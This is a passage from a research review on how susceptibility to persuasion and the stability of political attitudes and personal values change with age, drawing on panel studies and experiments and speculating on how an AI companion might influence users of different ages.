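Eaton and colleagues attribute middle-aged people's resistance to change partly to the power they hold, arguing that people in charge come to expect firmness of themselves. A 1991 survey asked 912 American workers 14 questions about their power at work, on matters such as supervising staff and recommending promotions, and the combined score peaked at around age 50. In Census Bureau data on about 810,000 adults, the share who were managers rose and fell with age in a similar way. In a survey of 553 people in three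 states, middle-aged people were the most likely to prefer having definite opinions to staying neutral.

To test whether power could cause that preference, Eaton and colleagues gave 49 students a vocabulary exercise. Some students worked on words such as "boss" and "dominate", and 62.5% of them then said that it is better to have definite opinions, compared with 24% of the others. The experiment was very small, and it measured whether students approve of having definite opinions, not whether they resist arguments.

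The main test was an online study of 1,449 adults who were neutral about the death penalty or supported it. They rated their view on a seven-point scale, read an argument against the death penalty, and rated their view again. Ratings changed least at about age 49 on the fitted curve, and only about a quarter of a point more at 18.

The curve also appeared only among men. Men who spent most of their working time supervising others changed less, and this explained part of the age pattern. Women's power at work also peaked in middle age, but neither their age nor their power was significantly related to how much they changed. Eaton and colleagues suggest that women in senior jobs may face conflicting expectations, to be firm at work and accommodating elsewhere, but did not test this.

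Careless answers are a problem here as well. Everyone in the analysis had first scored at or above the middle of the scale, and there was no comparison group that rated their view twice without reading the argument. People who scored that high by mistake would tend to score lower the second time even without reading the argument. If older people make more such mistakes, they would look easier to persuade.

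If Eaton and colleagues are right about men, a man's resistance to persuasion depends more on his job than on his age. A 66-year-old who retired last month might be easier to persuade than one who still runs a company. It would also be harder to predict how a middle-aged man would respond to an AI companion in private, where no employees can see whether he stands firm.

### More events, or more weight per event

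The telephone experiments suggest that young adults are easier to persuade than middle-aged people when both face the same challenge. But the changes the experiments measured were immediate, and most involved hypothetical questions. The political scientist Elias Dinas looked for a real event that had reached people of every age.

In *Opening "Openness to Change"* (2013), Dinas distinguishes two reasons why young adults might change more. They might have more of the experiences that change people, or they might give more weight to the same new information. To separate the two, he used Watergate, the scandal that began with a break-in at Democratic Party offices in 1972 and ended with President Nixon's resignation in 1974. It dominated the news for Americans of all ages over the same months. If young people change more only because more happens to them, Watergate should have changed the views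 of a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old about equally.

Dinas found that the young were more sensitive to it, as the impressionable-years model predicts. In his earlier doctoral thesis, *The Impressionable Years* (2010), he tested the effects of three major political events and found them much stronger in young adults than in older groups.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) explain why such events are hard to study. Everyone lived through Watergate, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and it coincided with other developments that may have changed people's views. The lack of an unexposed group matters less for Dinas's question, because he was comparing age groups with each other. The overlap with other developments is more serious. For instance, the Vietnam War was still going on, and the draft had threatened young men far more directly than their parents. People who live through the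 same scandal also differ in how closely they follow it.

Even if young and old people had equal exposure to Watergate, the young may have given it more weight because they knew less. Suppose people judge a party by averaging all the years they have watched it. A terrible year makes up one fifth of the record for a 20-year-old in her fifth year of following politics, but only one forty-fifth for a 60-year-old in his forty-fifth year. She changes her mind more than he does, although both use the same rule. On this account, the young are easier to change only on subjects where older people have a longer record to draw on.

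According to Dinas's thesis, people whose parents talk a lot about politics tend to keep talking about it in new company. They therefore meet more opposing views and may be more likely to leave their parents' party, especially when the political mood is against it. In a natural experiment, where circumstances rather than the researcher divide people into groups, Dinas also found that voting strengthened people's existing preferences, but only among the young. He attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a view that conflicts with what one has done. Some views formed in youth may therefore last because young people soon act on them.

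### A lifetime of events, weighted by age

In *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach went beyond single events and estimated how much each year of life contributes to a person's later vote. They began with a comparison much like the one Gelman had suggested for party loyalty in 2009, graphing white Americans' votes in the five presidential elections from 2000 to 2016. The curves for the five elections did not match when plotted by age, but their peaks and valleys lined up when plotted by year of birth. People born around 1941 and 1968 leaned towards the Republicans, and those born around 1952 towards the Democrats.

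Their model explains this with a running tally of political impressions. It takes the president's average approval rating in each year of a person's life and subtracts 50. If the president is a Democrat, the sign is reversed, so that a positive score always means a good year for the Republicans. The model then multiplies each score by a weight for the person's age in that year and adds up the results:

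- tally = (weight at age 1 × score that year) + (weight at age 2 × score that year) + … up to the person's present age

The tally influences the vote, along with the particular election, age itself, sex, race and region. Ghitza and colleagues estimated the weights from 215,693 survey responses by people born in 1937 or later, covering elections from 1960 to 2016. Because they used approval ratings, they did not have to infer what a generation lived through from its birth year alone. This helps separate the effects of age, period and cohort, provided that approval ratings are a reasonable stand-in for political events.

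| Age when the event happens | Estimated weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost zero |
| 2 to 13 | Rises steadily |
| 14 to 24 | Highest, especially around 18 |
| 25 to 59 | Falls gradually |
| About 60 | Back to zero |

An event at around age 18 affects party preference nearly three times as much as one later in life. *18 and Life* (2014) quotes a summary of an earlier version of the model, and that summary makes the comparison with age 40. By 40, a generation's party preference is more or less settled.

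The surveys did not include children, so the model infers the weights below age 18 from adults' votes. Someone who was 45 in 2012 was about 14 in 1981, when Reagan's approval averaged 66%. The model estimates how much that year must have counted at 14 to help explain votes 31 years later, and does the same for every other age and year. It assumes weights change smoothly from one age to the next, so it can't detect a sudden jump at, say, 13. An independent model by Bartels and Jackman used only one series of election surveys and produced weights that swung between positive and negative, so a very large sample seems necessary.

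The table below applies the method to people born in 1952 and 1968, using just two moments. Kennedy's approval averaged 88% in 1961, which gives a score of −38, negative because he was a Democrat. Reagan finished his presidency at 68%, which gives +18. The weights are invented but follow the published pattern.

| Year of birth | Kennedy, 1961 (−38) | Reagan, 1988 (+18) | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
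| 1952 | Age 9, weight 1: −38 | Age 36, weight 1.5: +27 | −11 |
| 1968 | Not yet born: 0 | Age 20, weight 3: +54 | +54 |

The person born in 1952 ends up leaning slightly towards the Democrats, and the person born in 1968 clearly towards the Republicans. Reagan's popularity counts for both, but twice as much for the younger one. In the real data, white voters born in 1952 are consistently 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than those born in 1968.

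The 1952 group moved most towards the Democrats between 1961 and 1966, when its members were only about 9 to 14, because Kennedy and Johnson were so popular for so long. Strong, prolonged influence can therefore shape people before the peak years. Events then mostly favoured the Republicans for roughly 25 years. Each of those years had less influence than it would have had at age 18, but together they gradually cancelled out much of the early effect.

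The model accounts for 81% of the variation in votes between groups. A simpler model with only the election, race and region accounts for 74%, so the better test is how much the tally adds within groups. Among white voters outside the South, adding the tally raises the share explained from 29% to 59%, but among minority voters only from 32% to 43%. The tally's effect is also more than twice as large for white voters as for minority voters. Ghitza and colleagues speculate that Black voters' steady support for the Democrats leaves little generational difference to explain, and that many immigrants were not in the country during their teens.

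The weights combine exposure, susceptibility and persistence, so they don't measure only how open people are at each age. An event gets a low weight at age 6 if children don't hear about it, if it doesn't move them, or if the effect fades by adulthood.

Ghitza and colleagues looked separately at how voters respond to the current election. If young people were simply easier to influence, elections should sway them more than they sway older voters. For Southern white voters and minority voters, the most likely estimate was no difference in effect between an 18-year-old and a 70-year-old. For other white voters, the effect was somewhere between 0% and 40% larger at 18. The evidence is inconclusive, but young and old people may respond to events to a similar degree, with the effect lasting longer in the young.

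### If a companion reaches every age equally

An AI companion could talk to a 20-year-old and a 65-year-old for an hour each every evening. To the extent that young people change more because more happens to them, this equal exposure would narrow the gap. The 65-year-old would probably change more than older adults did in panel studies, because most of those adults had friends and routines that seldom challenged them.

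The other explanation, that young people give the same information more weight, would carry over to a companion. The telephone experiments are the closest match, since everyone faced the same challenge in conversation. In the United Nations experiment, 57% of the youngest adults changed their minds, compared with about 44% of middle-aged adults. The youngest were therefore roughly 1.3 times as likely to change, a much smaller gap than the nearly threefold difference in the voting model. The two figures measure different things, but the first is probably a better guide to the effect of one conversation, and the second to what might remain decades later.

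How far this applies also depends on why young people give new information more weight. If they do so because they have less experience to weigh against it, the age gap should be wide on subjects older people know well, such as party politics, and narrow on questions that are new to everyone. A 60-year-old has watched politicians for forty years but has no more experience than a teenager of deciding whether a chatbot can be a friend. If youth itself makes people more open, the gap should appear on both kinds of question. Dinas's comparison can't show which explanation is right, because Watergate was about a president whom older people had known for decades.

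Younger children may still be open to influence, even though the weights before 14 are low. Few seven-year-olds follow a presidency, but a companion can talk to them about friends, school and fairness. In the early studies of suggestibility, children were much easier to sway than teenagers.

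## 2007 to 2025: when personal values settle, from childhood on

Researchers can track values from a much earlier age than political attitudes, because even a six-year-old can say whether she would rather stick to her own idea or go along with the other children. They show the youngest children pictures or short animations, each of a character doing something that expresses a value, and ask which are most and least important to the child, or most and least like the child. Teenagers and adults read short descriptions of people with different aims and rate how similar they are to each person.

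### Four groups of values

Schwartz sorts the values on his circle into four broad groups. Openness to change includes self-direction and stimulation, while its opposite, conservation, includes security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement includes achievement and power, while self-transcendence includes benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism. Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

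As people come to care more about one value, they tend to care less about its opposite, because the same act often serves one and works against the other. A girl who defends an unpopular opinion in class acts on self-direction and gives up some conformity. If she does this for years, she will probably come to value self-direction more and conformity less.

Part of this pattern, though, comes from how values are scored. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all their scores. A rise in one value must then be balanced by falls elsewhere. The theory predicts that these falls will come in opposing values, which the scoring alone does not require. *Value development during adolescence*, a study of 520 Jewish and Arab Israelis, found that compatible values changed together and conflicting values moved in opposite directions, as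 predicted.

### Children and adolescents

The Israeli adolescents were just under 14 on average at the first of four yearly surveys. Over those years they increasingly kept their positions relative to one another, and their values came to fit together better. Both Jewish and Arab adolescents came to care more about power and less about tradition. Self-direction rose only among the Jewish adolescents, so surroundings seem to influence the direction in which a 14-year-old's values change.

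Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 Italian students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18. They split Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones. Over three years, rank-order stability ranged from 0.30 for the freedom to decide one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules. Squaring these figures shows that scores at 15 account for 9% and 31% of the differences between students at 18. Some of the rest is random error, but the students' relative positions clearly changed a lot.

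The students look steadier when each one's ranking of the 19 values is compared with the same student's later ranking, with an average correlation of 0.66. But most people rank much the same values near the top, so even two strangers' rankings would look fairly similar. When Vecchione and colleagues removed this shared part, the average fell to 0.45. The Dutch correlations of 0.48 to 0.64 between people's rankings twelve years apart still include the shared part, so they probably overstate how settled those adults were.

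Some children's values change much more than others', and Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, looked for a way to predict which. They pooled 13 samples from six countries, with 7,126 children and adolescents aged about 6 to 18 when first surveyed. For each child, they measured how badly the ranking of values fitted the circle. A ranking fits badly if, for example, the child cares a great deal about achievement but hardly at all about power, its neighbour, or gives self-direction and conformity equal weight.

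Children with less coherent values showed more change in their values afterwards. The pooled correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how Daniel and colleagues measured coherence and change, so incoherence accounted for 2% to 16% of the differences in later change. Incoherence predicted change better when they compared children's values with the usual pattern in the sample than with Schwartz's theoretical circle. Age made little difference to how well incoherence predicted change, although older children's values were more coherent to begin with.

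Daniel and colleagues think that conflicting aims are hard to live with and push children to change. Careless answering would produce a similar result, because a child who ticks boxes at random in the first survey will look incoherent, then appear to change when he answers properly in the second. The correlations were indeed somewhat lower, at 0.15 to 0.29, when change was measured as a trend over three or more surveys, where one careless set of answers counts for less. I would therefore treat incoherence as a real but modest sign that a child's values are still unsettled.

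### Adults

Young adults' values are still settling. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

The longest records come from Germany. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used a national panel to follow 7,833 West Germans from an average age of 21 in 1990 to about 45 in 2016, although most people took part for only some of those years. Averaged over the four groups of values, the correlation between people's earlier and later values was 0.45 from age 21 to 23, 0.45 from 26 to 35, and 0.64 from 42 to 46. Correlations normally fall over longer intervals, so values seem to have kept settling well after 25. However, many new families joined the panel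 in 2010, so the later figures partly describe different people.

The average German also changed, mostly between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. On a four-point scale, conservation rose from 3.11 to 3.47 among people without higher education, while openness to change fell from 3.00 to 2.57. But the panel's measure of conservation was how important people considered having children and a happy relationship. New parents will probably rate children as more important even if they care no more about tradition than before.

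A second German panel avoids this problem because its questions directly covered social order, politeness and respect for tradition. It followed 242 people with ties to the peace movement from about age 28 to 46, and their conservation values also rose, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered. Unlike the general population's values, theirs did not become more stable with age. Average stability was 0.61 at the start and 0.57 at the end. They were highly educated and had stayed in an unpaid study for decades, so their values may have settled unusually early.

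Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing through adulthood, but more slowly than before. But each panel followed people born within about a dozen years of one another, so the effects of ageing are hard to separate from those of historical events. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that the financial crisis of 2007–08 may have contributed to the fall in openness.

In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found that average rank-order stability over twelve years was 0.34 among Millennials, 0.43 in Generation X, 0.47 among baby boomers and 0.40 in the oldest generation. The gap between generations was widest for self-direction, at 0.27 among Millennials and 0.57 among baby boomers. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used the same panel and included people who had missed some surveys, for a sample of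 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. It also found that change slows with age but continues into late adulthood.

Values may become slightly less settled again in old age. The oldest Dutch generation's values were less stable than those of the baby boomers. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016), a three-year study of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 in New Zealand, describes values as highly stable, except that women's conservation values were most stable at 50 and less stable afterwards. Leijen and colleagues suggest that awareness of death may lead older people to reconsider their priorities, or that some older people understand the questions less well, an uncertainty that has surrounded the life-stages model since 1981.

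The direction of change also matters for lasting influence. The Israeli adolescents came to value power more, and the Italian students came to value dominance more and benevolence less. Dutch Millennials moved the other way in their twenties and early thirties, away from power and towards benevolence, universalism and security. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) describes this reversal as a general trend in earlier research, with small effects. A companion that encouraged a 14-year-old's ambition might seem very influential at first, because she was already becoming more ambitious, but ten years of growing up could undo much of the effect.

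### Comparing the panels

| Panel | People | Ages | Interval | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, *Value development during adolescence* | 520 | About 14 at the start | 1 year, repeated | Rising |
| Italy, Vecchione and colleagues | 465 | 15–18 | 3 years | 0.30–0.56 |
| *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* | 270 | 20–28 | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
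| Germany, general population, Smallenbroek and colleagues | 7,833 | About 21–45 | 2–9 years | 0.32–0.72 |
| Germany, peace movement, Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 | About 28–46 | 3.5 years | 0.48–0.69 |
| Netherlands, Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 | 16–84 at the start | 12 years | 0.34–0.47, by generation |
| New Zealand, Milfont and colleagues | 3,962 | 25–75 | 3 years | High; women's conservation values peak at 50 |

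Comparisons between ages are safer within a study than between studies, so the last column does not show how one person changes with age. The Italian teenagers and the Dutch adults have similar figures, but the Dutch interval is four times as long. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite research in which values correlated at 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Some questionnaires also measure a value with a single question and others with several, and more questions usually mean less random error.

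The Dutch data give a rough idea of how much of the apparent change is error. Values correlated at about 0.53 from one survey to the next, on average two years later, and at 0.44 over all twelve years. If nothing but steadily accumulating change had lowered the short-interval correlations, six steps would have brought the figure down to 0.53⁶ = 0.02. The reasoning that Krosnick and Alwin applied to political attitudes works here too, if every survey is equally reliable and every step equally long:

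- one step: reliability × stability = 0.53
- six steps: reliability × stability⁶ = 0.44

Dividing the second line by the first gives stability⁵ = 0.83, so stability over each two-year step is 0.96 and reliability is 0.53 / 0.96 = 0.55. The corrected stability over twelve years is then 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80. If Millennials answered as reliably as everyone else, their corrected stability would be about 0.62, compared with 0.85 for baby boomers. The age difference remains after the correction, but even the youngest adults kept much of their original order.

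The two-year figure of 0.96 is slightly above the 0.90 to 0.94 that Krosnick and Alwin found for political attitudes after age 34. That fits the common view that values are harder to change than attitudes, although the questions, countries and decades all differ.

Personality traits, such as how sociable or anxious someone usually is, seem to settle sooner. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), combined data on the rank-order stability of 178,503 people. Stability rose through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a rise after 25. Earlier summaries had found that traits kept becoming more stable after that age, but most of that later rise disappeared once researchers had more and better studies. The same could happen with values, since only a few studies have followed the same people's values for many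 years.

### Strongly held values

Factors other than age also indicate how settled a value is. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults (average age 54) twice, two years apart. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and chose the most and least important in each.

The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55, but it differed greatly between weakly and strongly held values. Lake and colleagues used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely two sets of scores are related at different points in their range. The table shows four of their twenty values. The 20th percentile represents people who care little about the value compared with others, and the 80th represents people who care a lot.

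| Value | 20th percentile | Middle | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Achievement | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Power through wealth | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Caring for others | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Most values were much more stable in people who held them strongly. Lake and colleagues think people act more often on their strongest values, and that each act strengthens the value further. Personality traits did not follow this pattern. Sociability, for example, was about as stable in very sociable people as in very unsociable people.

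The exceptions were mainly benevolence and security, which were also the most popular values in the sample. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms lead people to act on these values whether or not they personally care about them. Bunched scores may also explain the results. If most people score near the bottom of the scale on power, small random differences will dominate at that end and lower the correlation there. Scores for popular values bunch at the top instead. Lake and colleagues argue that measurement error is not the main cause, partly because stability rises steadily and does not dip in the middle, but bunching could still exaggerate the pattern.

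If the finding holds, a 60-year-old who has never thought much about tradition may be more open to change on it than a 17-year-old from a devout family. Nobody under 18 took part, so it is unknown whether teenagers' strongly held values resist change as adults' do. They may resist it less, since teenagers have had fewer years to act on them.

### Experiments on social influence

To measure susceptibility in minors, researchers need to put the same pressure on people of different ages, as Visser and Krosnick did with adults. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues did this in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (2015) with 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London, aged 8 to 59. Each visitor rated how risky an activity was, such as crossing the road on a red light. They then saw a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or adults, but that a computer had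 generated at random, and rated the activity again.

Children aged 8 to 11 moved 33% of the way towards the rating they saw. The figure was 27% at ages 12 to 14, 18% at 15 to 18, 12% at 19 to 25 and 7% from 26 to 59. After rating a risk 4 out of 10 and then seeing a 7, a typical child aged 8 to 11 would move up by one point and a typical adult over 25 by about 0.2. Susceptibility therefore fell well before the impressionable years and kept falling during them.

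It is less clear whose opinion counts most. In the museum, 12- to 14-year-olds moved more towards teenagers' ratings than adults', while other age groups generally gave more weight to adults. A second study of 590 people, *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* (Knoll, Leung and colleagues, 2017), found that younger participants favoured teenagers' ratings only when the teenagers thought an activity was riskier than the participants themselves did. A brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* (Knoll, Gaule and colleagues, 2020), again found that girls aged 12 to 14 conformed more than adults, but this time both groups gave more weight to adults. These results make it hard to guess how a teenager would treat an AI companion, which may seem like a friend, an adult or an expert.

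Steinberg and Monahan (2007), in *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence*, found a different age pattern. They gave 3,676 people aged 10 to 30, many of them young offenders, pairs of equally respectable descriptions and asked which fit them better, such as people who would rather be individuals or people who would rather fit in with the crowd. Resistance to peers rose steadily between 14 and 18, with little change before or after. Researchers often cite this study alongside the experiments, but it used a questionnaire about how independent people think they are, and a 12-year-old who sincerely believes that she ignores the crowd may still follow it.

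Steinberg and Monahan also describe a 2005 experiment by Gardner and Steinberg that measured behaviour. During a risk-taking task, adolescents took twice as many risks when peers were present as when they were not, and college students took 50% more, while adults took no more. *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* found that young people became less susceptible to influence towards both helpful and harmful behaviour between the ages of 11 and 18.

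### Why younger people give way more

Dinas's research on Watergate left open whether young people are easier to influence because they are young or because they know less. Two experiments with adolescents suggest that both matter.

Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, tested about 780 people aged 14 to 24. Participants chose between less money today and more later, learned to predict another person's choices, and then chose for themselves again. Younger people shifted further towards the other person's preferences. The correlation with age was only −0.10, so age accounted for about 1% of the differences between people. However, the same participants also shifted less when retested about a year and a half later. Those who were unsure of their own preferences shifted most, and Reiter and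 colleagues found that this uncertainty accounted for the effect of age.

Ciranka and van den Bos (2025), in *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence*, separated uncertainty from a general readiness to follow others. They asked 166 people aged 10 to 26 to choose between a jar of marbles that always paid a small prize and one that might pay a larger prize or nothing. In half the trials, participants first saw what someone else had chosen. The model treats each person as if they had already seen a certain number of winning and losing marbles from the risky jar. When the other person chose that jar, the estimated chance of winning became:

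- new estimate = (winning marbles + weight of advice) / (all marbles + weight of advice)

Suppose the advice has a weight of 1. Someone who has seen one winning and one losing marble moves from 50% to (1 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 67%. Someone who has seen ten of each moves only to (10 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 52%. The second person moves less because they have more evidence to weigh against the advice, not because they are more stubborn.

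Overall susceptibility to advice declined from age 10 to 26, without a peak in adolescence. When participants had to judge the odds from samples, older ones behaved as if they had seen more marbles. When the odds were shown, age made no difference to their certainty. The weight participants gave to advice also fell with age, so inexperience explained only part of the decline. In their actual choices, the age difference appeared only when the advice favoured the safe jar. On a subject that is new to everyone, a 60-year-old's lack of experience may make her easier to influence than usual, but if people still give advice little weight in later life, she would be influenced less than a child.

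### Conformity is not value change

None of these experiments measured a change in values. A risk rating is closer to a belief, and the museum visitors gave their second rating moments after seeing someone else's. They may have forgotten the activity by the time they left. A real change in values would show up in many situations and last for months without prompting.

High susceptibility can also make a change less persistent, as the figures from Knoll and colleagues' museum experiment illustrate. In a hypothetical case, a child and an adult over 25 each hear a new view, then hear from five people who share their original view. As in the experiment, each speaker moves the child 33% of the way toward the speaker's view and the adult 7%. After all five, the child is still 0.33 × 0.67⁵ = 4.5% of the way to the new view. The adult, who moved less at first but also moved back less each time, is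 0.07 × 0.93⁵ = 4.9% of the way there, slightly further than the child.

The result would be different if the new view came from a companion that the child talked to every evening. Each conversation would renew the effect before parents and friends had fully undone it. The child's values could then stay close to the companion's for as long as the conversations continued. Whether they stayed there afterwards would depend on how settled they had become by then.

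## 2020 to 2026: whether adults change lastingly at all

Adults often answer a survey question differently from how they answered it two years earlier, but some who have changed their answer will soon drift back. Krosnick and Alwin's method can't show whether lasting or temporary change is more common, because it assumes that real changes carry over from one interview to the next. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey tested that assumption in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020).

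### A test that needs three surveys

Kiley and Vaisey write active updating and settled dispositions as two equations. The baseline is one that formed before the study began, and a deviation from it may be a temporary influence or an error:

- active updating: answer now = last answer + new change, or yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ
- settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + temporary deviation, or yₜ = U + vₜ

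Under both models, answers can change a lot or a little. The models differ only in whether a change lasts, and testing that requires a third survey.

Suppose Nora and Tom rate, from 1 to 10, how important it is for children to obey their parents. Nora answers 4 in 2006 and 8 in 2008, while Tom answers 8 and then 4. If both are updating their views, the best guess for 2010 is each person's latest answer, 8 for Nora and 4 for Tom. If both vary around a fixed baseline, the two answers are equally good clues to it, and the best guess is their average, which is 6 for each person.

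Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

- expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

Here φ (phi) is the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and moves towards 1 as people update. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, from 0 if people answer at random to nearly 1 if they are very consistent. α is a constant that adjusts for the average answer. If the average is 5 in every survey and β is 0.8, then α is 1, and the equation gives these predictions:

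| φ | Nora (4, then 8) | Tom (8, then 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

In a real panel, researchers infer φ from the third answers. If people like Nora give clearly higher third answers than people like Tom, φ must be above 0.5.

### What 183 questions showed

Kiley and Vaisey used three panels from the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, run between 2006 and 2014. Each panel surveyed the same people three times over four years. Of the 183 questions about attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, answers to 75 showed no evidence of updating, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most questions.

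One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Its φ was 0.62, higher than that of at least three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept the new answer the third time, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

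That count is probably too low, because it includes people who changed for good in the group of whom half are expected to revert. If 37 people changed for good and half of the other 220 kept their new answer by chance, 37 + 110 = 147 people would have kept it. Those 37 would be about 1.6% of the sample. The same adjustment would roughly double Kiley and Vaisey's other estimates, but lasting change would still be rare, since those estimates are mostly below 1% and never above 5%.

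Noisy questions also hide lasting change. In the Dutch values panel, the rough estimates were a reliability of 0.55 and a stability of 0.96 over two years. If real changes carry over, answers should correlate at about 0.53 over two years and 0.51 over four. With those correlations:

- φ = (0.53 − 0.53 × 0.51) / [(0.53 − 0.53 × 0.51) + (0.51 − 0.53 × 0.53)] = 0.53

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, so φ can be close to 0.5 even when people do not return to a fixed baseline. Their results are good evidence that lasting change is small compared with the noise in people's answers, but weaker evidence that nearly everyone has a fixed baseline.

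### Which views changed for good

Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. During these years President Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage, and some leading Republicans began to support it too. Support for legalising marijuana also grew nationally, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Few individuals changed their minds about it lastingly.

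Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ. It was very high (0.95) in only one panel, where a new president had taken office between the first and second surveys, so people were judging a different government.

Changes in behaviour, such as going to church or to a bar, lasted more often than changes in private opinions. Changing party also tended to last more than moving between liberal and conservative. Kiley and Vaisey argue that someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who make it easier to keep going. An AI companion might similarly support a new opinion by returning to it every evening, but other people might not notice if the user later dropped it.

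Few of the questions come close to values in Schwartz's sense. One of these is whether children should obey or think for themselves, which sets conformity against self-direction. People's answers to it did change lastingly, but only in a small share of cases. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may be a cause.

Age made less difference than the impressionable-years model suggests. Of the 108 questions with some evidence of updating, only 22 showed a fairly consistent age difference, and younger people updated more on 14 of those. On some, including whether most people can be trusted and whether one is liberal or conservative, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30, which fits the impressionable-years model. On others, such as government spending on health care, updating weakened but did not disappear, which fits the increasing-persistence model.

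On the remaining eight questions, older people updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few 25-year-olds have had to think about. People may be most open on a subject at the age when it first matters to them. If so, a 70-year-old who talks to an AI companion about moving in with her daughter could be easier to influence on that subject than a student.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), by the same two researchers, tests how well each model fits all three answers instead of how well it predicts the third. They analysed each panel separately, which gave them 536 data sets from the same 183 questions. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going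 to a bar and having a gun in the home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it, so changes in the answer should last.

The results were less conclusive for individual questions. For 58 of them, the data favoured settled dispositions in at least one panel and active updating in at least one other. The method also can't show how many people changed, and it can miss lasting change that is rare.

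### Longer panels and the size of the change

Four years is a short time in which to detect change in adults. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades. His model gave each person a starting level and a steady drift up or down, with temporary deviations around that line. It also allows for effects that take years to appear. For example, a difficult childhood might influence someone's views on family only when they start one of their own.

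Of Lersch's 428 measures, 297 fitted this model best and 112 fitted settled dispositions best. Active updating, in Kiley and Vaisey's sense, was not the best fit for any of them. Lersch concluded that adults do change persistently as they move through life. But the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

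Kiley and Vaisey then joined three other researchers to measure how much adults change, since both sides had found at least some change on most questions. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, analysed 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, covering adults aged 18 to 79. They divided the variation in answers into stable differences between people, lasting change within people, and temporary swings or error. Their measure, ω (omega), ignores the last part:

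- ω = lasting change / (lasting change + stable differences)

Stable differences usually made up 55% to 70% of the variation, and lasting change made up 3% to 8%. If those shares are 60% and 6%, for instance, ω is 6 / (6 + 60) = 0.09. The median ω across all items was 0.094, and the highest was 0.26. ω was among the highest for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders, and very low for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. A later version of the paper, with 610 items, also concluded that change is common but explains little of the difference between people.

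Edelmann and colleagues infer that most differences between adults go back to childhood, adolescence and early adulthood. Their measure can't establish that, because it compares change during one panel with everything that happened to people beforehand. If a woman became religious at 45 and joined a panel at 50, her religiousness would count as a stable difference. When the researchers dropped the last survey from each person's record, ω usually fell, so longer panels would probably show more change. The measure also counts a view that someone adopted and then gave up several years later as temporary variation, although those years might matter a great deal to the person.

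Education seems to make a difference too. On more than 80% of the American questions, change was a larger part of the variation among people without a college degree than among graduates. ω was almost four times as high among people without a degree when the question was whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. College may settle people's views, or the two groups may differ in other ways, such as age and social class. If college is the cause, people who don't go may remain open to change for longer.

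### Marriage, work and retirement

Lersch attributed lasting change to new roles and surroundings but, as Edelmann and colleagues point out, did not measure those directly. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) did, using four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement.

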